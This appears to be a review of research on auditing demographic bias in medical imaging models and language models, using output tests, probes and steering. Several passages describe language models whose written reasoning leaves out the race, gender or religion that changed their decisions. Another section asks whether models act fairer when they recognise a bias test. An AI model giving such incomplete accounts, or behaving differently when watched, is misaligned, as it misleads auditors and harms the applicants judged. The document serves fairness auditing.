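The largest study of this question found that models which encoded more demographic information made more unequal errors. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR. They trained three models, each from a different random start, for every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes (age, race, sex, and race and sex combined), six training methods and 12 settings. Some of the methods were designed to remove demographic information or to give smaller groups more weight.

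To measure encoding, the researchers trained a probe on each model's features. To measure unequal errors, they compared how often the model missed disease in two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. The largest gaps, between age groups, reached 30%. They left out models that diagnosed poorly overall, then correlated the two measures:

| Diagnostic task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and error gap |
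|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

These links are much stronger than most of those in language models, and the design may explain why. Both measurements came from the same kind of scan, and the probe used the same features as the diagnosis. Similarly, Orgad and Belinkov found a strong link only when they ran their probe on data from the task itself.

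The reported p-values imply that each correlation is based on roughly 25 to 35 models, far fewer than the total. That is enough to rule out chance, but it doesn't show that the models were using age or race, because some training settings might make a model encode more demographic information and, separately, make its errors less equal. More direct evidence comes from intervention studies, such as the one described earlier in which erasing demographic information from X-ray models reduced age-related gaps.

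This kind of correlation can be used to audit models. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes measuring how strongly each model in a set encodes an attribute and checking whether fairness changes with the strength of the encoding. The method needs many versions of a model, so it suits a developer better than an outside auditor who has only the finished model.

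For "no finding", the models with the smallest error gaps between age groups tended to have the largest differences in calibration (*r* = −0.85). Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match actual rates of disease, so a doctor using such a model could trust a predicted risk of 30% for patients of one age but not another.

### What happens at a new hospital

A model that is fair on its developer's data may not be fair elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested their models on X-rays from other institutions in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that diagnosed well on the original data also tended to diagnose well on the new data, but fairness carried over less consistently. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between fairness gaps across age groups in the original and new data was 0.98. For collapsed lung, the correlation for gaps by sex and race was −0.50, so the models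 that were fairest on the original data tended to be the least fair on the new data. Of 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three more had a positive correlation below 0.5.

In these tests, an internal measurement provided useful information that the original behavioral results did not. The models that encoded the least demographic information were often among the fairest on the new data. A developer choosing among models with equally small error gaps could therefore use a probe to help pick one for a new hospital, but would still need to test it on that hospital's patients.

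## Which biases do common output tests miss?

Common output tests can miss stereotypes that a model doesn't express when asked directly, biases that appear only in realistic prompts, and biases involving attributes that nobody thought to test. Researchers have found examples of all three by using better output tests, without looking inside the models.

### Stereotypes that direct questions miss

GPT-4 looked almost free of bias on standard tests in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of the ambiguous questions in the BBQ benchmark, and it treated groups almost equally in 70 yes-or-no decisions. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) points out that question benchmarks can also count a refusal to answer as fairness.

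Bai and colleagues then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a word association test, adapted from one that psychologists use on people. The prompt lists words and asks the model to write one of two labels after each. In one response, GPT-4 labeled seven school subjects "girl", of which five were humanities, and seven "boy", of which five were sciences. The score is

(share of "girl" subjects that are humanities) + (share of "boy" subjects that are sciences) − 1 = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

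A score of 1 means every answer follows the stereotype, −1 means every answer goes against it, and 0 means there is no overall association.

In their preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai and colleagues report stereotypes in 19 of the 21 categories they tested, but their tables mark only 15 to 17 of them as consistent, depending on the wording of the prompt. The scores also depended heavily on the labels. The average score was 0.71 when the models had to attach "black" or "white" to pleasant and unpleasant words, but −0.03 when the labels were surnames meant to suggest Black and White people. One possible reason is that "black" and "white" have negative and positive meanings unrelated to people. Another is that the surnames, such as Johnson and Miller, are weak signals of race.

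In a second test, the models were asked to divide two roles between two people. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a couple, Julia and Ben, then decided who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. In a hiring version, it tended to recommend the White candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. The models refused about 20% of these decision prompts. In the rest, they disadvantaged the marginalized group significantly more than half the time, though the bias was weaker than in the word test.

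To see whether the two kinds of bias were related, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in one prompt. For each one-point rise in the association score, the odds of a decision against the marginalized group were 2.68 times as high. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the probability of such a decision would be 73% at a score of 1. The link may be weaker in practice, because the decisions in this test closely matched the word lists and GPT-4 made them just after writing out its associations.

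The researchers also compared the word test with an internal measure in Llama 3 8B, a small model with published weights. The two measures agreed when averaged by stereotype but not on individual prompts, and the word test predicted decisions better.

A forced choice between two people can reveal a preference that separate questions can miss. Suppose a model would rate Ben 7.1 out of 10 for a management workshop and Julia 7.0. It would approve both if asked about each separately, but choose Ben every time if it could have only one. GPT-4 was less biased when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time. It said yes 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science, and 100% for humanities. An auditor should therefore use comparisons to test a system that ranks applicants, and separate decisions to test one that accepts everyone above a threshold.

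### Word associations in newer models

Newer models show similar associations, although some show much weaker ones when they reason before answering. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test for the 15 stereotypes that had given consistent results, running each test 50 times with reasoning and 50 times without.

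| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the clearest because the same model ran in both modes. The first row compares two different OpenAI models, so something other than reasoning may explain part of that drop.

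Reasoning did not weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore" (peace, health) and "cause" (damage, illness). The models linked these words with pleasant and unpleasant ones about as strongly with reasoning as without it. Apsel and Jones suggest that when the models reason, they apply values about social groups learned in training, but the study did not test this explanation. Apsel and Jones also warn that a model could score lower on this test and still show the same biases elsewhere.

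*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) applied the word test to seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in the word test most of them paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

### Reactions to dialect

Dialect can also act as a proxy for race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), the researchers showed language models texts in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, and in Standard American English, then asked about the writers without mentioning race.

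One set of texts contained 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into the standard dialect. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" became "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". A second set contained unrelated tweets in each dialect. This is less controlled but more realistic, since speakers of different dialects also tend to write about different things. The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says ... tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives that might come next. They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. The two sets gave similar results, so the main figures combine them.

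In the 2024 preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, and the five adjectives it favored most included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". Its top five for speakers of African American English included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant".

The preprint also compares GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained using people's ratings of its answers. Hofmann and colleagues scored the top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

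| How the researchers raised race | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Showed text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the first change is statistically significant. An auditor who only asked direct questions would have concluded that the newer model was much less prejudiced. Larger models processed the dialect better than smaller ones but showed stronger stereotypes about its speakers.

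Dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used the standard dialect. When the prompt said the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty over a life sentence for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard dialect speakers.

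The translated tweets are good evidence that the dialect itself made a difference, because their meaning stayed the same. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the results. The size of the effect in real use is much less certain. A model judging a defendant from one tweet has no other information, and a stereotype might influence it less if it had a full case file. Models newer than GPT-4 may also behave differently.

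### Effects that appear only in realistic prompts

A model can pass a paired test when the prompt is short but fail the same test when the prompt resembles one an employer might write. Karvonen and Marks showed this with 111 real IT resumes. They changed the names to suggest Black or White men or women and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

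With simple prompts, these instructions kept the differences in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap across all the models and settings was 12 points, averaged over the four instructions. The gaps always favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men, and gender gaps were generally smaller than racial ones.

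Small changes to the prompt could make the bias disappear or return. When the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the Meta details no longer produced a measurable racial gap. But the gap came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected almost everyone. An auditor who tested only one of these prompts could have found the bias or missed it, depending on which prompt they used.

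Meta's description of its culture included phrases about diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favor underrepresented groups. When Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases, the gaps stayed about the same. Their experiments do not show what else in the company details caused the bias. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, which real employers normally supply.

These results run in the opposite direction from the hiring example in the word association study, where GPT-4 tended to recommend the White candidate for the better job. The two studies used different models and tasks. Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to divide two jobs between two invented people, while Karvonen and Marks asked for a separate decision on each real resume.

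### Colleges as proxies

Karvonen and Marks also tested what happens when an employer removes the names from resumes. They added one line to the anonymous resumes, saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of one of four colleges. Two of these, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black. Georgetown and Emory are in the same two cities and have similar academic standing, but most of their students are White.

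The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. Across this test and another involving a highly selective employer, the largest gap was 7.6 points. A college can also suggest prestige or an area of study, so the gap alone does not prove the models were responding to race.

The best evidence that the models were inferring demographics from candidates' colleges comes from their internal representations. The researchers applied affine editing to race and gender directions derived from synthetic prompts with names and pronouns, and this also greatly reduced the gap between colleges. In all the realistic tests on four open models, the gaps that remained after editing were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Where the models had shown no bias, editing changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. Editing helped explain and reduce the bias, but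 the researchers had already detected it by comparing outputs.

### Attributes that nobody listed

Auditors who work from a fixed list of protected traits will miss any bias that involves something else. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for other attributes. Their method needs only black-box access and works as follows:

1. Sort the applications into ten groups of similar texts, and show a language model three from each group. Ask it which attributes might affect a decision, without showing it any decisions.
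2. For each attribute, have a language model write two versions of each test application, one that adds or emphasizes the attribute and one that removes it. Another model checks whether the versions differ in other ways. This check eliminated 42% of the proposed attributes.
3. Submit both versions to the model under test and apply McNemar's test to the decisions that flip.
4. Add more applications in stages. Stop early if the evidence for an attribute is already very strong, or if it has almost no chance of becoming significant.
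5. Discard the attribute if the model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of the flipped cases.

Testing many attributes increases the risk of false alarms. With 50 attributes that have no effect and the usual cutoff of 5%, two or three would appear significant by chance. The method therefore divides the cutoff by the number of attributes tested, which would lower it to 0.1% in this example.

The last step limits the results to biases that the models did not mention in their written reasoning. The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications, and found these unmentioned biases:

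| Task | Whom the models favored | Models affected, out of 7 | Difference in acceptance rates, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Black applicants | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Members of minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | People with proficient English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
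| Loans | People who wrote formally | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Racial minorities | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

A standard audit would probably have covered gender, race and religion, but not the ability to speak Spanish, English proficiency or formal writing. The Spanish bias appeared when QwQ-32B screened applicants for a software job that didn't require any particular language. A follow-up experiment suggested that the model was responding partly to ethnicity or culture, not just to the ability to speak another language.

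Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect on decisions, whether or not it is unfair. A lender would struggle to justify approving a loan because the applicant wrote formally, and this preference could disadvantage people with less education. The same preference might be reasonable when hiring for a job that involves writing to customers. An auditor still has to judge whether the effect of each attribute is unfair.

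To check the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favor or disfavor particular attributes without disclosing it. The search detected 34 of the 40 planted biases, always with the correct direction. Results were also fairly consistent across five runs of the loan test on Gemma 3 12B. All five found a gender bias, and four found a preference for proficient English. The individual findings are less certain, because about a third of the reported biases had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, and the language, fluency and formality effects did not consistently carry over from one task to another. The search also can't find an attribute that the first language model doesn't suggest.

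### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it can fail to reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks checked the explanations from every setting in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a significant bias. They searched for keywords and had GPT-4o review the explanations, and found none that mentioned race or gender.

In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had specifically trained to reason, recommended interviews at rates 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates, and its decision on 63 resumes changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. Its written reasoning for those resumes never mentioned race or gender. If the 63 cases are a fair sample, the true rate of such mentions could still be as high as about 5%. Some of the decisions may have changed at random, in which case there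 was no influence of race or gender to mention, but chance alone would not produce such a large gap in interview rates.

Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one version, saying the applicant's debts were too high relative to income. It approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Each explanation seems sensible by itself, so an auditor can see the problem only by comparing them. When religion changed this model's decision, the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses.

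Training a model to reason did not clearly make its explanations more complete. On loan applications, QwQ-32B had the same number of unmentioned biases as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without the same reasoning training.

Output tests can also wrongly suggest bias, because a model can mention a trait without using it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background as a benefit for diversity. In lending, it noted the background but called it irrelevant, a claim that only a paired test can check.

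The automated search found no unmentioned biases for Grok in admissions, but it had discarded 87% of the attributes because Grok discussed them openly. Those attributes may still have changed Grok's decisions. An auditor who wants to find every bias, not just the unmentioned ones, should leave out that filter.

### Do models behave more fairly when they recognize a test?

A model that recognized a bias test might answer more carefully than it would in real use, so ordinary output tests would understate its bias. The experiments above do not show that this happens, because none compared a model's decisions when it recognized a test with its decisions when it did not.

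Some results would fit the explanation that models recognize when they are being tested. Karvonen and Marks found more bias in realistic prompts, which look less like a test, but the company details in those prompts also gave the models new information about the job. Recognition also doesn't readily explain why, with the same company details, the bias disappeared when the models had to give reasons and returned when the employer became more selective. Apsel and Jones found less stereotyping when some models reasoned first. Reasoning might have given those models a chance to notice the purpose of the word test, but Apsel and Jones did not check whether they noticed it.

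A more direct experiment would keep the applications and the job the same but add a sentence to half the prompts saying that they are part of a fairness audit. A smaller gap between groups in that half would mean that the notice made the model fairer. The researchers would also need to check how often the model treated the other prompts as tests, since a model that always did so would show no difference.

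## What have model internals revealed that output tests did not?

Researchers examining model internals found that gender affected credit decisions and race affected simulated court verdicts in models that had looked nearly fair in simple output tests. They also found that some models represent certain groups of users as more expert than others, and traced one stereotype to the way a model represents an ambiguous word. The credit finding has the strongest support, partly because a better output test produced much the same result.

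### A steering audit in six steps

Cyberey and colleagues set out a full procedure for auditing decisions by steering. In their main example, a bank uses a language model to judge loan applicants, and the auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Establish how people will use the system. The bank enters an applicant's profile, and the model answers "Good" or "Bad" credit risk.
2. Decide what the output should and should not depend on. It should not depend on gender.
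3. Write test inputs that match this use, with the applicant's gender set to "unknown".
4. Extract a steering vector for gender from a separate collection of texts.
5. Steer the model toward one gender and then the other for each test input, and record the outputs.
6. Calculate how much the output changes on average, and compare the result with the largest change that would be acceptable.

For step 4, the researchers used sentences ChatGPT had written to reflect common gender stereotypes. They weighted each sentence by how strongly the model's output probabilities favored one gender. The vector therefore captures stereotyped traits and occupations as well as words like "she".

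Step 5 changes each activation *h* to

*h*′ = *h* − ρ*u* + λ*v*

Here ρ is how far the activation extends along the gender direction *u*, measured from the average for neutral texts, so subtracting ρ*u* makes the activation neutral. The vector *v* is *u* rescaled so that λ runs from about −1 for strongly masculine texts to 1 for strongly feminine ones. The researchers tried values of λ across this range in steps of 0.2.

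The sensitivity score is the slope of the straight line that best fits the outputs against λ. If the predicted probability of bad credit averages 45% at λ = −1, 40% at 0 and 35% at 1, the slope is −5 percentage points. The slope estimates the same directional derivative as TCAV, but it keeps the size of the effect. It describes a move from neutral to one end of the scale, so the change across the whole scale is twice as large. A paired test instead measures the gap between applicants labeled male and female, so an auditor can't compare its result directly with the slope.

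### Gender and credit

Cyberey and colleagues applied the procedure to four simulated tasks: credit scoring for 1,000 German loan applicants, criminal trials, university admissions and multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They tested three general models, each with about 8 billion parameters, and a specialized model for law, finance and medicine.

The credit-scoring experiment compared steering with a paired test that changed the stated gender, and repeated the steering with a vector from a second dataset. In the table, a negative number means the model predicted bad credit less often for women.

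| Model | Stated gender | Steering | Steering, second vector | Names almost exclusive to one sex | Names at least 90% one sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.82 | −4.26 | −1.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −0.93 | −2.94 | −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 or −1.78 | −1.17 | −1.78 or −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.03 |
| Fin-Llama3 | 1.10 | −3.66 | −2.15 | −1.84 | −0.44 |

(Two tables in the paper swap the Qwen values, so both appear here.)

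An auditor who changed only the applicant's stated gender would have found almost no bias in Llama and a small bias against women in Fin-Llama3. Steering indicated that both models favored women. To find out which result was right, the researchers ran another output test, replacing the stated gender in the same profiles with first names from US birth records. With names given almost exclusively to one sex, Llama's gap was −4.26 points, and Fin-Llama3's gap changed sign, matching the steering result.

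The names experiment is good evidence that steering detected a real dependence on gender. It also shows that an auditor could have found this dependence without access to the models' internals. Steering was still useful because it gave the researchers a reason to try a stronger signal.

The size of the bias is less certain. When the researchers included all names that were at least 90% female or 90% male, Llama's gap shrank to −1.26 points, much closer to the stated-gender result than to the steering result. This wider group includes many ordinary names. Names almost exclusive to one sex may also convey more than gender.

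### How far steering pushes a model

A steep slope matters for real applicants only if their profiles differ noticeably along the gender direction. Cyberey and colleagues set the scale using stereotyped sentences about men and women, which they acknowledge may not represent the inputs in an actual audit. A profile mostly about debts and savings may stay close to neutral even if it includes the word "female".

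Suppose that changing "male" to "female" in a profile moves Llama's activation by only 0.14 on the λ scale. With a slope of −5.11, the expected gap is

0.14 × (−5.11) ≈ −0.7 points

This is almost exactly what the paired test found, so the two methods would agree completely. The model would be sensitive to gender, but the word in the profile would signal gender only weakly.

An auditor could check this by recording where real profiles fall on the scale. The researchers did something similar for names. A name's position along the gender direction correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of girls among babies given that name. But they measured those positions in the prompt "The gender of [name] is", which draws more attention to gender than a loan application does.

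*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a more direct check of how much interventions change activations. After interventions on Gemma 3, the activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, and their cosine similarity with the originals was above 0.99. Lengths normally varied about as much between inputs, from 0.90 to 1.11. Cyberey and colleagues don't report a comparison like this.

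They did test whether steering disturbed the model's use of other information. For each variable in the credit profiles, such as credit history, they calculated a Sobol index:

*S* = variance of the average output across the variable's values / total variance of the output

An index of 0.33 means this variable alone accounts for a third of the variation in the model's predictions. For the five most important variables, steering changed the index by at most 0.01. Stating the applicant's gender changed it by up to 0.02, and adding a name changed it by up to 0.07. In admissions, steering changed the indices by up to 0.05.

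The small changes suggest that steering did not disrupt the model's use of credit history or savings, but they don't rule out every side effect. If the gender vector also contained something unrelated to gender that raised every applicant's risk by 10 points, neither the variation between applicants nor any Sobol index would change.

### Race and convictions

The results for criminal trials are harder to interpret. As in Hofmann and colleagues' imaginary trials, the only evidence was a sentence in African American English or the standard dialect. Cyberey and colleagues extracted one race vector from sentences in the two dialects and a second from texts that people wrote from the perspective of different racial identities. They also ran two output tests, changing the dialect in one and stating the speaker's race in the other. A positive number means more convictions for Black speakers in the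 output tests, or more convictions when the model is steered toward the Black end of the scale.

| Model | Dialect | Stated race | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B (legal) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

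Saul-7B has the most striking result, a slope of 19.66 points where the dialect test found a gap of 2.91. But the second vector gave a slope of 4.62, less than a quarter as large. The researchers think the slopes differ because they took the two vectors from different layers and scaled them differently. The evidence that steering Saul toward the Black end raises convictions is fairly consistent, but an auditor couldn't report the size of the effect with confidence.

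For the other three models, both output tests pointed in the opposite direction from steering. When the prompt stated the speaker's race, all four models convicted Black speakers much less often than White ones. These gaps were larger than most steering effects, so an auditor who relied only on steering would have missed the models' strongest reaction to race.

The methods may disagree because each one changes something different. Cyberey and colleagues found that the models often associated a sentence with a different racial group from the one in its label, so the race vector and the dialect test may not capture the same concept. Stating someone's race might also trigger a correction learned in post-training, but the researchers did not test that explanation. They also did not run a version of the credit names experiment for convictions to see which results would carry over to more realistic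 cases.

On the admissions and medical tasks, most models showed gaps of less than 1 point with both methods, so steering does not indicate bias in every task. Steering was also not always more sensitive than output tests. In admissions, when the application stated the applicant's race and gender as well as a matching name, Qwen's acceptance rate was 3.18 points higher for Black applicants than for White applicants, while its two steering slopes were only 0.88 and 0.14.

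### Whom models represent as experts

A model could also represent one group as less competent and still treat its members the same. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They averaged the activations for sentences in which people described themselves as experts, then subtracted the average for sentences by beginners. The difference is an expertise direction *e*, and the score for a new prompt is how far its activation extends along that direction:

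*E* = *h* · *e* / ‖*e*‖

The researchers gave the models 2,000 work-related questions from 20 occupations and added a line about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman." They recorded the expertise score at the end of the prompt. They reasoned that a model should answer in more complex language if it represents the user as an expert, so they measured behavior by the answer's reading level, which they calculated from its sentence length, word length and share of unfamiliar words.

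The expertise score behaved as expected in several checks. It was higher when the user had a relevant job, and higher for adults than for children. Steering toward expertise also raised the reading level of the answers, and steering away lowered it.

The direction also affected hiring decisions. Fuentes and Mueller tested this on the resumes from Karvonen and Marks's study. They steered with *e* and with a second direction, which they derived by comparing relevant and irrelevant resumes for the same job.

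| Model | Direction | Hired, steering away | Hired, no steering | Hired, steering toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Expertise | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Relevant resume | 39.4% | 48.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Expertise | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Relevant resume | 71.4% | 78.2% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Expertise | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Relevant resume | 2.7% | 95.3% | 100.0% |

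The direction may represent something broader than expertise. Candidates Llama rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it hired. Steering toward "collaboration" or "adaptability" also raised the hiring rate to 100%, and the directions for many of these traits were similar.

Fuentes and Mueller also claim that gender and race change the expertise score even when the models' behavior shows no difference. But the paper's main text describes differences by race and gender, while the caption of its main figure reports no significant ones. The appendices support a narrower claim, that scores differ between groups for particular models and occupations but not in a consistent direction. For example, Gemma-2-9B's scores were higher for Black and Hispanic women than for other groups, and considerably lower for White men. Adding the user's occupation reduced the gaps between these groups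 but did not remove them.

For hiring, the main text concludes that the internal signals differed between groups although hiring rates did not, but the appendix reports no significant differences in either. Gemma-2-2B's average expertise score, for example, was between 34.91 and 35.07 for all four combinations of race and gender. The experiment shows that the expertise direction can change who gets hired, but not that an applicant's race or gender affects hiring through that direction.

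Reading level did differ between some groups. Answers to high-income users were more complex than answers to low-income users, and an appendix reports a small but consistent advantage for Asian users. Where reading level showed no difference, the gap in expertise scores may have been too small to affect the answer. Fuentes and Mueller steered by 5 to 10 times the full difference between experts and beginners to change the reading level.

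### When a model represents "black" as a color

Internal methods can also help explain a bias that an output test has already found. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with an aligned version that had also gone through post-training. In some of their 9,232 prompts, they asked the model whether it agreed with a stereotype, such as a link between "black" and weapons. In others, they asked it to assign "black" and "white" to a pair of words, such as "walkman" and "grenade".

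Alignment reduced the share of biased answers to direct questions from 49.6% to 8.1%, but on the word association prompts it raised the share of answers that linked "black" with weapons, guilt or negative traits from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random answers would give 50%. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model gave the stereotyped answer only 38.5% of the time.

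The names result suggested that the aligned model was treating "black" and "white" as colors. To test this, Sun and colleagues turned to the smaller 8B versions of the model. They copied the activation for "black" or "white" from a word association prompt into a second prompt, which asked whether a blank word referred to race or color. They then measured how the copied activation changed the probability of each answer:

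race-blind score = change in P(color) − change in P(race)

A positive score means that the activation represents color more than race.

| Words in the association prompt | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "black" and "white", described as colors | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.345 | −0.038 |

In the aligned model, "black" and "white" scored almost the same whether or not the prompt described them as colors. The base model did not clearly represent the words as either race or color. Sun and colleagues suggest that alignment trains a model to avoid stereotypes when its activations represent race, so the safeguard fails when they represent only color.

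Replacing the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced stereotyped associations in the aligned 8B model from 97.3% to 71.2%, and changes to the early layers had the most effect. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples in which the words referred to race reduced the figure to 42.4%. But many of those examples also described discrimination, so the model may have learned to be careful about fairness as well as to recognize the words' racial meaning.

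These experiments support the idea that the word's meaning affects the association, though nobody observed the safeguard itself switching on or off. The aligned 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of direct questions, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model, so a mechanism in one may not fully explain the other. The researchers also had the 70B model describe its own activations in words. On the association prompts, the aligned version produced about 74% fewer descriptions related to race than the base version did.

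The same evidence raises doubts about whether the association is racial bias. If the aligned model represents "black" only as a color, the association may come from the color's negative meanings, which could also explain Bai and colleagues' results for "black" and "white". Sun and colleagues count an association as bias if someone who sees the output could plausibly interpret it as racial. The output is biased by that standard, whatever the model represents internally, but it is still weak evidence of how the model would treat a Black applicant.

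### Is a latent association already a bias?

Researchers disagree about whether an internal association counts as bias if it has not affected any output. Fuentes and Mueller say it does. They define bias as a mechanism through which irrelevant attributes, such as race, influence a model's internal estimate of a person's abilities, and they count an effect on that estimate even if the model's answer stays the same.

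Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers, argue in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that such associations are dangerous because they can resurface. They tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. It approved 27.27% of applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in 22 pairs, 12 in favor of the White name and 10 in favor of the Black one.

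They then averaged the difference between the activations for Black and White names and added multiples of it to the model's activations on 32 approved applications with White names. The largest multiple turned almost all the approvals into rejections. Steering in the opposite direction had little effect.

That strength was 40 times the average difference between the two groups. At the layers the researchers measured, the difference was about 1% of the size of a typical activation, so the intervention added a vector about 40% as large as a typical activation. Grant and colleagues question whether activations remain realistic in experiments that multiply features by as much as 15. Vectors from later layers worked at only 10 times their original size, but they were much longer before scaling.

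As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann steered with differences between names from the same racial group, which had much less effect. These vectors were also shorter, so unless the researchers rescaled them, the same multiplier produced a smaller change in the model's activations. Results from the other models were inconclusive. Steering Qwen2.5-14B had the strongest effect on applications with Black names rather than White ones, and steering Llama-3.1-8B often prevented the model from giving either of the two allowed answers.

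Hu and colleagues take the opposing view that a model has to represent race to understand much of what people write, and that bias begins when it uses that information wrongly. They hold this view even though they found neurons that promote offensive racial terms. Abdullah X likewise considers association and treatment separate things to measure, because models that strongly associated surnames with status barely used those associations in decisions.

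Part of this disagreement comes from using "latent bias" to mean two different things. A model that represents a name as probably Black has encoded race, but it hasn't necessarily linked race to creditworthiness. If the name also lowers the model's internal estimate of the applicant's reliability, the model has learned an unfair link, even if a later layer cancels its effect. Tripathy and Buckmann's vector captures the difference between Black and White names, so it shows that the model encodes race. Only a realistic intervention could show that the model also links race to risk.

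Their fine-tuning experiment has the same limitation. They trained the model to reject applicants with Black names by adjusting only 5,888 of its 12 billion parameters. This shows how small a change can make a model discriminate, but the training itself could have created the link between race and rejection, as long as the model already encoded race.

Their prompt experiment is better evidence that the link already existed. A second language model searched for instructions that would lower approvals for applicants with Black names without explicitly asking for racial discrimination. On 500 new pairs, the most effective prompt led Gemma to approve 37.6% of applicants with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names. However, that prompt told the model to consider whether an applicant's name suggested "social credibility", which comes close to asking it to discriminate.

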